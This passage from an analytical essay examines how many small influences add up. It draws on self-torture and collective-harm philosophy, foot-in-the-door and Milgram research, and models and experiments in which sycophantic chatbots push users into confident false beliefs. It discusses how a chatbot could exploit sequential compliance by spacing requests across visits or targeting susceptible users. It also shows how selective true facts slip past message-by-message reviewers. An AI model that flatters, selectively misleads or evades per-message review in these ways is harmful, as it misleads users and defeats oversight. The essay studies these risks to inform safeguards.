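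Elson defends the standard theory. He argues that "turning the dial is always worth it" is a tolerance principle like the one about heaps, and is false for the same reason. He illustrates this with a precise version of the puzzle in which each payment is worth 5 units of utility, while the total disutility of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. The tenth turn adds a little over 4 units of disutility, so it is worth taking. The eleventh adds nearly 6, so the man should stop at setting 10. He remains better off than at the start until setting 15, so he could make five bad choices before he would find a loss by comparing his situation with his starting point.

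Real preferences are less precise, so the best stopping point is a zone where it is unclear whether another turn is worth it. Elson recommends stopping somewhere in that zone, because any setting outside it is clearly worse than some setting inside it, and no setting inside it is clearly better than the others. He admits that this works only if adjacent settings feel at least slightly different. If they feel identical, he finds it hard to see how refusing $10,000 could ever be justified, and he doesn't think anyone has fully solved that version of the puzzle.

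### A thousand torturers

The self-torturer inflicts every step on himself. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks what happens when the steps come from different people. He imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turned a switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made the pain perceptibly worse, but by the end the victim was in severe pain.

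The torturers then change their procedure so that each presses a button that turns the switch on each of the thousand machines once. Every switch is still turned a thousand times, so the victims suffer as much as before. But each torturer can now say that he has made nobody's pain perceptibly worse.

The old procedure matches sequential composition, and the new one matches population composition, since each torturer now affects many people once. But the victims end up in severe pain only because a thousand torturers all do this. Similarly, an assistant, a news feed and a dozen advertisers could each push a user slightly in the same direction. None of them would break a limit on how far each may move her, however far she moved in total.

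Parfit thinks the torturers still act wrongly under the new procedure. One of his explanations is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He also accepts that an act can harm someone imperceptibly. On that view, each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms, which together are as bad as the torture he used to inflict on one person.

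### Must some step make a difference?

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that pain can get worse without feeling worse, since pain is bad because of how it feels. He argues that Parfit's case can't occur as described. Kagan's version has one victim and a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels nothing when all the switches are off and is in tremendous pain when they are all on. Suppose no switch makes a difference the victim can perceive. With all the switches off, he says he isn't in pain. With one switch on he feels the same, so he must give the same answer, and so on up to a thousand. But with all thousand on, he says he is in pain. So at least one switch must make a perceptible difference.

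The change needn't be dramatic. Kagan suggests that the victim might begin to hesitate, or report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Even if the victim notices no difference when he compares two neighbouring states directly, he might feel the same with 66 switches on as with none, but different with 67. Similarly, the coffee drinker can't taste a difference between the fiftieth and fifty-first cups until he compares each with the first.

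If some switches make a difference and nobody knows which, flipping any switch does some harm in expectation. In Kagan's example, a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders, but a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of one purchase is one chicken. The same reasoning applies to the torture machine. The differences made by the thousand switches, taken in order, must add up to the difference between no pain and tremendous pain, so someone who has no idea where his switch falls in the series should expect it to add a thousandth of the total.

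Kagan thinks that only the difference an act makes, or can be expected to make, should count. This differs from giving everyone an equal share of the blame. If five people rescue 25 others and four would have been enough, an equal share credits each rescuer with five lives, although any one of them could have stayed home without changing the outcome. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day could buy the sixty-seventh without making any chicken suffer.

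Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that Kagan had not ruled out cases in which no single act makes a difference. Kagan's argument proceeds through a series of small steps, much like a sorites, and its most doubtful assumption is that a change in what the victim says reflects a change in what he feels. If an experimenter asks him at each step whether he is in pain, his answer has to change somewhere. But "in pain" is vague, and a man who has to answer yes or no may change his answer at a step where his experience stays the same.

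Kagan anticipates part of this. He treats the answers as spontaneous reports of experience, so a difference between them indicates a difference in how the victim feels. He also says he isn't trying to solve the sorites, since one more grain could make a visible difference without turning a non-heap into a heap. This only partly answers the objection, because a single change of answer might be arbitrary. And as Tenenbaum and Raffman argued against Arntzenius and McCarthy, a small change in how often the victim gives each answer is little evidence to him of how he feels now.

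*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending consequentialism against Nefsky, argues that such cases are always misdescribed. It holds that either many of the acts make very small differences or a few trigger large ones, and that the expected harm is much the same either way. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, criticizes the appeal to expected harm because a supply chain may have enough slack that one purchase is much less likely to affect production than the simple average suggests.

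This dispute matters less for influence on beliefs. Kagan rejects imperceptible pain because of what pain is, but he allows that other parts of a person's well-being may change by imperceptible amounts. A belief can become slightly stronger without the person noticing. If an assistant moved a thousand undecided people from 50% to 52.5% confidence, a researcher might detect the change in their choices even if none of them felt any different. So it is much easier to argue that each influence does a small but real harm than that each switch on the torture machine does.

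### A rule that permits small influences

Suppose a developer allows a system to exert any influence that is insignificant when judged alone. There are good reasons for such a rule, since almost every reply has some effect on its reader and nobody could investigate them all. The rule is probably right for an isolated influence, such as a poster that someone walks past once.

Over a long series of exchanges, however, the rule relies on a tolerance principle: if a user's state is acceptable and an exchange changes it insignificantly, her state is still acceptable. Repeating this step can justify any final state. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the system can still take the user equally far by using more exchanges.

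On Kagan's view, and on Arntzenius and McCarthy's, the rule amounts to something like a rounding error. A café that recorded every loss under 50p as zero could lose 40p on each of a thousand coffees, £400 in all, and report no losses. The remedy is to count each exchange's expected effect, however small, toward an influence budget.

The developer would have to calculate the charge carefully. In Kagan's example, if exactly 67 people buy chickens, the butcher would have placed the same two orders without any one of them. Similarly, if three apps reassure a user about the same belief and any two would have convinced her, removing any one app would change nothing, so each app's effect could be measured as zero. The charge for each influence has to reflect what it adds to the ones before it, so that the charges together account for the whole change. An average charge is also suitable only for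 a system that has no specific information about the user. If a system can predict that its next reply will tip her into cutting off a friend, the average charge would be far too low for that reply.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's position implies that the developer should judge the whole trajectory. Each exchange might be acceptable alone even though the series is not, so an evaluator who looks harder won't necessarily find a faulty exchange. A reviewer who sees one exchange at a time, without the history, is in much the same position as the self-torturer with amnesia. Each approval may be reasonable given what the reviewer knows.

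This still doesn't tell the developer which reply to block. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't see this as a problem for people, who often stop browsing the web in time to finish a memo without choosing the exact moment in advance. But those people want to finish the memo, while a system rewarded for every additional reply has no comparable reason to stop unless its designers provide one.

Quinn and Elson suggest another option, which is to set a somewhat arbitrary limit. Voting ages work this way, since nobody becomes fit to vote overnight on their eighteenth birthday, but a country still needs a definite age. Tenenbaum and Raffman report an argument by the philosopher Michael Bratman for keeping to such a limit. If the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25 and then goes on, he has little reason to think he will keep to any later plan, so he can expect to continue to the last setting and regret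 it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a person could rationally stop at 26, with more money and pain that feels no worse. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers both the plan-based solution and theirs incomplete. Tenenbaum and Raffman's reply seems right as advice to a sensible person. It is less convincing as advice to the designer of an automated system, because any argument for one exception at 25 works equally well at 26, and the system may face that choice with millions of users.

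The limit also has to apply to the right comparison. A half-cube threshold will never stop the series if each cup of coffee is compared with its neighbour, but it will stop the series at the fifty-first step if each cup is compared with the first. For a user, the corresponding comparison is between her present beliefs and a baseline. A developer could combine all three approaches by counting the estimated effect of each exchange, judging the total over the whole trajectory, and fixing the limit before the conversation starts.

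### When the steps change the judge

Electric shocks hurt the self-torturer but don't change his values. At setting 1,000 he hates agony as much as he did at setting 0, so he can recognize that he went too far. The arguments above rely on values staying the same. Tenenbaum and Raffman, for instance, assume that the smoker's preferences don't change and that the man with back pain wants the same things as before.

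Influence on preferences can remove that stability. After sixty replies about her quarrel, a user might prefer to live without her friends and be glad that she cut them off. Unlike the self-torturer, who would pay a fortune to go back, she might refuse an offer to restore her old preferences.

This undermines several of the solutions. Bratman's reason for keeping to a plan is that abandoning it would lead to regret. If the system changes what the user wants thoroughly enough, she won't regret it, and his argument no longer gives her a reason to stop. Elson's stopping point is where further pain outweighs the money. If every step also makes the user care less about what she is losing, that point may keep getting further away.

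Kagan's proof has a similar problem, because it works only if the victim gives different answers at the two ends of the series. Suppose an evaluator asks the user after every exchange whether her views are still her own. She might say yes every time, including at the end, because her idea of what counts as her own view has changed along with her views. Her answers would then not show that any step had made a difference.

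One response is for the evaluator to ask her at the start which changes she would find unacceptable, and then hold the system to her answer. But like any baseline taken at the start, this would also count good changes against the system, such as coming to love opera after a year of lessons. Letting only her later self judge would have the opposite problem of excusing any system that changed its users completely enough. In the self-torturer's case, the earlier and later selves agree, so there is no need to choose between them.

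Beliefs about facts are easier to assess than preferences because they can be checked against something outside the user. If her friends never cheated her, her belief that they did is false, however confident she has become. Her preference for living without them can't be true or false in the same way, so to judge that change, an evaluator would have to look at how it came about, including whether the system kept leaving out reasons that might have led her to want something else.

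## Foot-in-the-door and other sequences of requests

The self-torturer turns the dial for the thousandth time for the same reason he turned it the first time. His earlier choices don't make the next offer more tempting, but real people's earlier choices may affect their later ones. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied whether agreeing to one request changes how someone responds to the next. If it does, a series of small requests could achieve more than the sum of their separate effects.

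Changing the order of influences helps test whether they simply add up. If they did, a push of 0.1 followed by a push of 0.3 would have the same effect as the reverse, so an effect of order suggests that one influence has changed the force of another. The test isn't conclusive, because if early pushes partly wear off, a strong push also has more effect when it comes last. Better evidence comes from cases where the person's answer to the first request affects how she responds to the second.

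### A small sign and a large one

*Foot-in-the-door* is a technique for making people more likely to agree to a large request by first getting them to agree to a small one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced the technique to psychology in 1966 with two experiments in Palo Alto, California.

In the first experiment, the researchers telephoned housewives and asked them to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to go through the cupboards and classify every household product. One group had answered a few questions about soap for the same caller three days earlier. A second group had agreed to answer the questions, but the caller never asked them. The caller had only introduced himself and his organisation to a third group, so that the researchers could check whether familiarity alone made a difference. The fourth group heard only this large request.

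In the second experiment, researchers went to people's homes and asked them either to sign a petition or to display a small sign. The subject was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person, who claimed to represent a different organisation, asked the residents for permission to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. A control group received only this second visit.

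| First contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|
| *Experiment 1: a two-hour inspection of the home* | |
| None | 22% |
| Caller introduced himself | 28% |
| Agreed to answer questions | 33% |
| Answered the questions | 53% |
| *Experiment 2: a large sign about safe driving* | |
| None | 17% |
| Petition about California's beauty | 47% |
| Small sign about California's beauty | 48% |
| Petition about safe driving | 48% |
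| Small sign about safe driving | 76% |

The petition about California's beauty differed from the lawn sign in both subject and task, and different people made the two requests. Nothing in the petition was a reason to put up an ugly sign about driving, yet people asked to sign the petition were almost three times as likely as the control group to accept the lawn sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request may start to see themselves as the sort of person who helps with good causes. If so, the first request worked by changing how they saw themselves, rather than by giving them a reason to agree to the second. However, each group in the second experiment had only about twenty people, so the percentages are imprecise.

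### Later studies found a much smaller effect

Later researchers mostly found smaller effects. Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the published studies in 1983 and found a weak average effect. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. A second meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), found a correlation of 0.17 between using the technique and gaining compliance, even under the best conditions. If about half of people agree overall, that means compliance rises from roughly 41% to 59%. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.6 for Freedman and Fraser's comparison between the two safe-driving signs and no first contact.

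*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that no later study has found an effect as large as the original one. In its direct replications, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. People also became less willing to comply in general over that decade. So a technique that worked on Californians in the 1960s may not work as well elsewhere, or on people who have spent decades refusing telephone surveys.

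*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found that the technique required a prosocial topic, such as a charity or a public campaign, so it may not help a company sell a subscription. An incentive for the first request also made a difference, but the delay between requests did not. Jerry Burger's 1999 review found stronger effects when people carried out the first request, when someone told them that this showed how helpful they were, and when the second request continued the first.

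Burger also identified conditions under which the technique can backfire, such as when people learn that few others agree to such requests. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger tested another in *When Manipulation Backfires* (1999). After participants agreed to a small request, either the same person or someone else made a larger one, either immediately or two days later. Participants complied more than a control group except when the same person made the larger request immediately, in which case they complied less. They may have felt that they had done their share, or noticed what the requester was doing.

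Because a chatbot is always the same requester, this suggests that its first request could make a user less likely to agree to a second one in the same conversation. But the chatbot could wait until the user's next visit to make the second request. A designer who tested the technique only within single conversations might wrongly conclude that it fails.

### Changing the terms, or asking for too much

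The *low-ball* technique gets someone to agree to an attractive offer and then makes it less attractive. A car dealer might agree on a good price with a customer and then give a reason for raising it. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1978 by asking students to take part in an experiment that started at seven in the morning. When the researchers mentioned the time at the outset, 31% agreed and 24% turned up. When they asked the students to take part before mentioning the time, 56% agreed and 53% turned up.

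Both groups heard the same facts before making a final decision, so the difference came from the order in which they heard them. The technique has a reputation for being robust, but Burger and Caputo (2015) note in their meta-analysis that not all studies of it find an effect.

*Door-in-the-face* starts with a request so large that almost everyone refuses it, followed by the smaller one the requester wanted all along. In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to accompany a group of young offenders on one trip to the zoo. Half of them agreed, compared with 17% of students who were asked only about the zoo.

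*Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a replication with 410 people on a campus in Cologne, 45 years after the original study, that found almost the same pattern. But the average effect is small here too. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* found that using the strategy had a correlation of 0.14 with people saying yes, and only 0.08 with their doing what they had agreed to.

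Foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face are mostly compatible, although agreeing to the first request is supposed to help in one case and refusing it in the other. Their effects depend on who makes the second request, and when. In another of Cialdini's 1975 experiments, 56% of students agreed to the smaller request when it came from the person they had just refused. Only 11% agreed when it came from someone else, compared with 32% of those who heard no earlier request.

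*To comply or not comply*, a field experiment from the same year, also found that a refusal could carry over to a new requester. The researchers telephoned people and asked them to answer either 8 questions, which almost anyone would do, or 50, which almost nobody would. A different organisation later asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Compared with people who had received no earlier call, those who had received the small request agreed more often and those who had received the large one agreed less often.

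These results are hard to explain if each request adds a fixed amount of pressure. Refusing a large request can make someone more or less willing to accept the next one, depending on who asks. Agreeing to a small request usually makes someone more likely to agree to the next, but it can make them less likely to agree if the same person asks again too soon.

The techniques would also look different to a reviewer who reads one message at a time. In foot-in-the-door, every request can be open and reasonable. Door-in-the-face needs an obviously unreasonable request, which the reviewer could flag. In the low-ball technique, each message may be true, but the first omits a drawback that the second reveals. The reviewer would have to read both messages together to notice that the person agreed before learning of the drawback.

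### Milgram's thirty switches

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are perhaps the best-known case in which people took many small steps toward something terrible. An experimenter told participants to give a "learner", played by an actor, an electric shock for every mistake. The switches started at 15 volts and rose in 15-volt steps to 450. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. In one version of the experiment, 26 out of 40 participants continued to 450 volts, according to *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (Smith, 2017).

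If 65% of people get through thirty switches, an average of only about 1.4% of those remaining refuse at each one. Someone who watched a single switch would see almost everyone comply and learn little about how many would reach the end.

In 1981, Steven Gilbert suggested that the small steps between shocks helped produce the obedience in Milgram's experiments. The first shock did little more than signal that the learner had made a mistake. Someone who had given it had little reason to refuse a slightly stronger one, and so on up the scale. Grzyb and Doliński, in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, call this "multiple foot-in-the-door". They cite experiments from 1976 and 1981 as evidence that repeated small requests work in other settings, but acknowledged in 2017 that nobody had yet demonstrated this effect in Milgram's.

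Milgram's experiments can't show how many participants would have obeyed without the gradual steps, because he used the same thirty-step scale in every condition. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of these conditions, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% reached the top of the scale. Eight factors predicted whether participants continued, including how directive the experimenter was, how close the learner was, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey.

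Researchers could test Gilbert's hypothesis directly by asking some participants to start with a severe shock. Grzyb and Dolinski tested the hypothesis in two studies in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020). In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), they list it as one of several explanations but defend Milgram's own. Milgram thought that participants entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as carrying out someone else's orders and felt less responsible for the result.

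The agentic account also has problems. When Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, the fully obedient ones assigned the experimenter only slightly more than they assigned themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people who have just finished giving shocks may blame themselves more than they did while giving them.

Another explanation is that people find it unpleasant to defy someone face to face. Grzyb and Doliński report Künstler's analysis of Milgram's conditions. On average, about 55% of participants continued to the end when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with about 11% when it didn't. This is strong evidence that gradual steps are not enough on their own, because few people completed the same steps when they could stop without a confrontation. The analysis doesn't show whether the steps made a difference to those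 who did fear a confrontation. Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, similarly describe participants as torn between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to cause trouble for the experimenter.

Others argue that participants obeyed because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals. But FORRT's *Behavioral Study of obedience*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, cites a 2025 study in which obedience was close to Milgram's original levels and did not differ significantly with the location or stated purpose of the research.

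If fear of confrontation explains most of the obedience Milgram observed, his results have little bearing on chatbots, since a user can close the chat without confronting anyone. Gilbert's account would apply to chatbots more easily because it relies only on each step being close to the last one, but it also has the least direct support of the accounts.

### Why an early yes might matter later

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why agreeing to one request makes people more likely to agree to another. These explanations make different predictions about a system that can wait for months, remember everything a user has told it, and tailor its requests to her.

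*Self-perception theory* holds that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Someone who signs a petition without being paid or pressured may conclude that she cares about the cause. This would explain why the effect can survive a long delay and a change of requester. It would also explain why incentives matter, since someone who is paid has another explanation for what she did. If the theory is right, a system could benefit from a user's earlier agreement to a request from another person or system, even after a long delay.

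The theory also predicts that a first request that takes more effort should work better, because agreeing to it is stronger evidence of what a person is like. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* didn't find this, and judged the theory to be seriously flawed. Dolinski (2009) raises a different problem. He found in two simple studies that people normally receive several requests a day and refuse some. If agreeing to a request on Monday makes someone see herself as helpful, it is unclear why refusing others on Tuesday and Wednesday doesn't undo that before a researcher returns two weeks later. This objection would be weaker if she used an assistant all day, because the assistant could make many of the requests she receives and choose ones she would accept.

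According to explanations based on consistency, people want their actions to fit what they have already said and done. *Commitment and Consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2014) points out that almost any relevant act can serve as the first step, including completing a survey or reading an article, and that some strategies use several such acts. If a user tells a chatbot that her friends can't be trusted, her statement might therefore work as a commitment, even though the chatbot never asked for anything. A chatbot with a long memory could also remind her of something she said months ago and would otherwise have forgotten.

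One source of support for this view has weakened. According to the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and may change their attitudes to reduce it. In the classic test, people write an essay against their own opinion, and researchers measure whether they come to agree with it, especially if they felt free to refuse. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* repeated this test in many laboratories and concluded that the test may not provide robust evidence for the theory. People might still want to be consistent for other reasons, such as their reputation, but concern for reputation may be weaker in a private chat.

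Explanations based on obligation focus on the relationship with the requester. In door-in-the-face, the requester appears to make a concession by asking for less, and the other person feels that she should make one in return. This fits the finding that the technique works only if the delay between requests is brief. Obligation may also explain low-balling. In 1981, Burger and Richard Petty found that people who had agreed to an initial request were more likely to accept a more demanding one from the same person, but not from someone else.

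If people comply because they feel obliged, a system may not gain much by spacing out its requests, since the feeling can wear off between visits. But a system that has helped someone every day for a year might have built up a lot of goodwill. All the requesters in these experiments were human, so the results don't show whether people feel obliged to software in the way they feel obliged to a person.

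Personalisation could matter under any of these explanations because people respond differently to the same sequence. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter to the president about helping the homeless, and a few days later asked them to help with a food drive. Only students with a clear and stable view of themselves showed the usual foot-in-the-door effect.

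An average effect can therefore understate what a selective system could do. If a technique raises compliance by 17 percentage points on average but has no effect on half the population, it must raise compliance in the other half by 34 points. A canvasser at the door can't tell which half a person belongs to, but a system with a year of that person's conversations might make a good guess.

### From two requests to hundreds

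Most of this research involves one preparatory request and one target request, so it can't show whether the effect would keep growing over a long series. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to roughly doubling the odds that someone agrees, if about half of people agree overall. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of agreeing to a large request, and one earlier agreement doubles her odds, raising the chance to 18%. If each of five earlier agreements doubled her odds, the chance would be 78%. But if she comes to see herself as a supporter after the first agreement, and the next four only confirm it, the chance would stay near 18%.

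Refusals also limit how far a series of requests can go. A user with a 95% chance of agreeing to each request would have less than an 8% chance of agreeing to fifty in a row. *To comply or not comply* found that a refusal can make people less willing to agree later, so a system that pushes too hard could undo its earlier progress. It could reduce this risk by making only requests that the user would almost certainly accept, but such requests might be too trivial to change how she sees herself.

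The basic technique can work when software makes the requests. In an online experiment published in 2021, Martin Adam, Michael Wessel and Alexander Benlian found that people were more likely to give feedback to a customer-service chatbot if it had first asked them for something smaller. But this experiment too used a short sequence of requests in a single session, and giving feedback is a modest favour.

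This research gives fairly good evidence that one exchange can change the effect of the next, so measuring each message alone is not a reliable way to predict the effect of a sequence. It gives much weaker evidence that such changes keep compounding, since the average effects are small and the sequences short. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different numbers of preparatory requests, say one, five or fifty, over the same period, then make the same final request of everyone. They would also have to count the people who dropped out. Otherwise, the group that had accepted fifty requests would look unusually compliant just because the less compliant people had already left.

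## How true and agreeable answers can lead to a false belief

In the foot-in-the-door experiments, agreeing to one request changed how people responded to the next. Conversations about facts can work similarly. What a user says affects which facts a chatbot gives her, and those facts affect what she says next. In February 2026, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum published a mathematical model of this loop. They asked whether *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says, can cause a *delusional spiral*, in which a user becomes more and more confident in a false belief over a long conversation. The user in their model reasons perfectly logically from the replies she gets, so faulty logic can't explain any spiral.

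### One round of the model

The user starts out undecided on a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model, the true answer is that they are safe. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, which reproduces and extends the model, divides each round into four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
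2. The bot privately samples two facts, which are like the day's headlines. One might be that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot.
3. The bot reports one fact to the user.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Each fact has a 3/5 chance of favouring the true answer and a 2/5 chance of favouring the false one. The *sycophancy rate* is the probability that, in a given round, the bot gives the reply that most supports the opinion the user has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately. To support the user, a fabricating bot can misreport a fact, while a truthful bot can only choose which of the two facts to report. Neither bot is set up to promote a particular answer, so if the user changes her mind, sycophantic replies will support her new opinion.

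Chandra and colleagues call a spiral *catastrophic* if the user becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. At that point, she might act on it, for example by cancelling a vaccination. They tested an unsuspecting user, who assumes that the bot is impartial, and an informed user, who knows that it may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. The informed user estimates the sycophancy rate from the bot's replies while also learning about vaccines.

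### The truthful bot, worked by hand

The truthful bot is simple enough to analyse by hand. The calculation below is not from Chandra and colleagues' paper, but it uses their likelihoods.

A fact that favours the falsehood would be 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood were true as if it were not (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each such fact moves an unsuspecting user's log-odds towards the falsehood by ln 1.5, or about 0.405, and a fact that favours the truth moves them equally far the other way. If she starts at 50% confidence in the falsehood, eleven more facts for it than against it take her to 98.9%, and twelve, the minimum for a catastrophic spiral, take her to 99.2%.

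An impartial bot reports a fact favouring the falsehood 40% of the time. If the bot is instead truthful but fully sycophantic, and the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both facts favour the truth, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It therefore reports a fact favouring the falsehood 64% of the time. If she says that vaccines are safe, it reports a fact favouring the truth 84% of the time, by the same reasoning.

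Let p be her belief in the truth, which is also the chance that she voices it. The next fact favours the truth with probability

0.84p + 0.36(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.48p.

This equals one half when p is about 29%. On average, her belief moves towards the truth when p is above that tipping point and away from the truth when p is below it. If an undecided user receives three more facts for the falsehood than for the truth, her belief in the truth falls to 23%, which is below the tipping point.

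When p is 50%, the formula gives 60%, the same as for an impartial bot. Evaluators who looked only at the first replies to many undecided users would therefore find the right balance of facts. To detect the sycophancy, they would have to compare each reply with what the user had just said.

A user below the tipping point can still recover, because at least 36% of the facts she hears favour the truth. Across all possible sequences of facts, about 15% of undecided users end up 99% confident in the falsehood, after about 40 rounds on average. With an impartial bot, fewer than 1% do.

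### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The table compares the rate of catastrophic spirals with the baseline, the rate for an impartial bot.

| | Unsuspecting user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating bot | Above the baseline from a sycophancy rate of 0.1, rising to 50% at full sycophancy | Much lower; above the baseline at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining |
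| Truthful bot | Lower than with fabrication, but above the baseline from 0.1 and rising | Low, but above the baseline from 0.2 and rising; higher than with fabrication |

The figure is 50% because a fully sycophantic fabricating bot gives the user no information about vaccines. It only repeats her opinions back to her as evidence, so she is equally likely to end up on either side. Konigsberg reran the model with 50 rounds per conversation and found that 44.5% of unsuspecting users spiralled at a sycophancy rate of 0.8.

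Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that fabricated facts at random. Unsuspecting users spiralled less often with this bot than with the sycophantic fabricator, so false information alone doesn't explain why users spiral with the sycophantic one. The sycophantic bot's errors reinforce whichever belief the user already leans toward, which random errors do only by chance.

The truthful bot misleads informed users more than the fabricating one does. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because sycophancy is harder to detect when the bot only selects among real facts. A fully sycophantic fabricating bot agrees with the user every time, while an impartial bot would agree with her ten times in a row less than 1% of the time. A truthful sycophant still contradicts her in 16% to 36% of rounds, depending on which opinion she voices, so it looks much more like an impartial one.

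However, the risks for informed users are all necessarily small. A user who reasons perfectly and correctly models how the bot might behave is right at least 99% of the time when she reaches 99% confidence. Since both answers were equally likely at the start, she becomes that confident in the falsehood in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible. Konigsberg's informed users, who faced a fabricating bot, became that confident in the falsehood less than 0.2% of the time.

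### True messages and misleading selections

A fact-checker would pass every message from the truthful bot, and would also pass the whole conversation, since it contains no false statement if none of its messages do. But the conversation can still give an inaccurate picture of the evidence, because that also depends on the facts the bot left out.

The user can still learn the truth from the facts the bot reports if she knows how it selects them, though an unsuspecting user can become certain of a falsehood from equally accurate messages. If she knows that the bot is truthful and fully sycophantic, she should move her log-odds by only 0.27 instead of 0.405 when it agrees with her, because it would have agreed if either fact had supported her. When it disagrees, she should move them by 0.81, twice the usual amount, because both facts must have gone against her. These updates move her towards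 the truth on average, whatever she currently believes. She even learns slightly faster than she would from an impartial bot, because each reply gives her information about both facts.

Truthfulness also protects users less when the bot has more facts to choose from. Chandra and colleagues used two facts per round for convenience. With ten, at least one would favour the falsehood 99.4% of the time, so an unsuspecting user would fare almost as badly with a truthful bot as with a fabricating one. A real chatbot can draw on far more than ten facts about a contested subject, so preventing fabrication may help considerably less in practice than in the model.

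### Experiments with selected truths

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar mechanism on 557 people. Participants had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

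| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Instructed to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Someone who guessed "increases by two" might get 8-10-12 from the confirming chatbot, which fits both the guess and the true rule and so doesn't help to tell them apart. The default chatbot had no instructions to be agreeable, yet its effects were close to those of the confirming one. The evidence on confidence is stronger than that on discovering the rule, because the difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots was not statistically significant. More people also dropped out before giving a final rating in the random condition (16%) than in the confirming one (2%). The task took about five minutes,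 and nobody had a personal stake in the answer.

In Batista and Griffiths's model, the bot generates examples as if the user's stated guess were true. They also show mathematically that each user becomes more certain of her own guess, while the average belief in each possible rule across all users does not change.

One-sided facts also seem to matter when people discuss their opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The one-sided presentation of facts caused this effect, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased, so it may be fairly realistic to assume that users don't suspect one-sidedness.

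Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested deliberate persuasion rather than sycophancy. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. GPT-4o raised their belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points.

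Part of this reduction occurred because the chatbot failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often arguing against it instead. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the original. It still made some false claims, but belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Costello and colleagues distinguish the *local truth* of each claim from the *global truth* of the conclusion and suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

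### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have studied how someone can influence a rational person by controlling what evidence she sees. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She acquits everyone if she sees no evidence, and convicts only the guilty 30% if an investigation reveals the whole truth.

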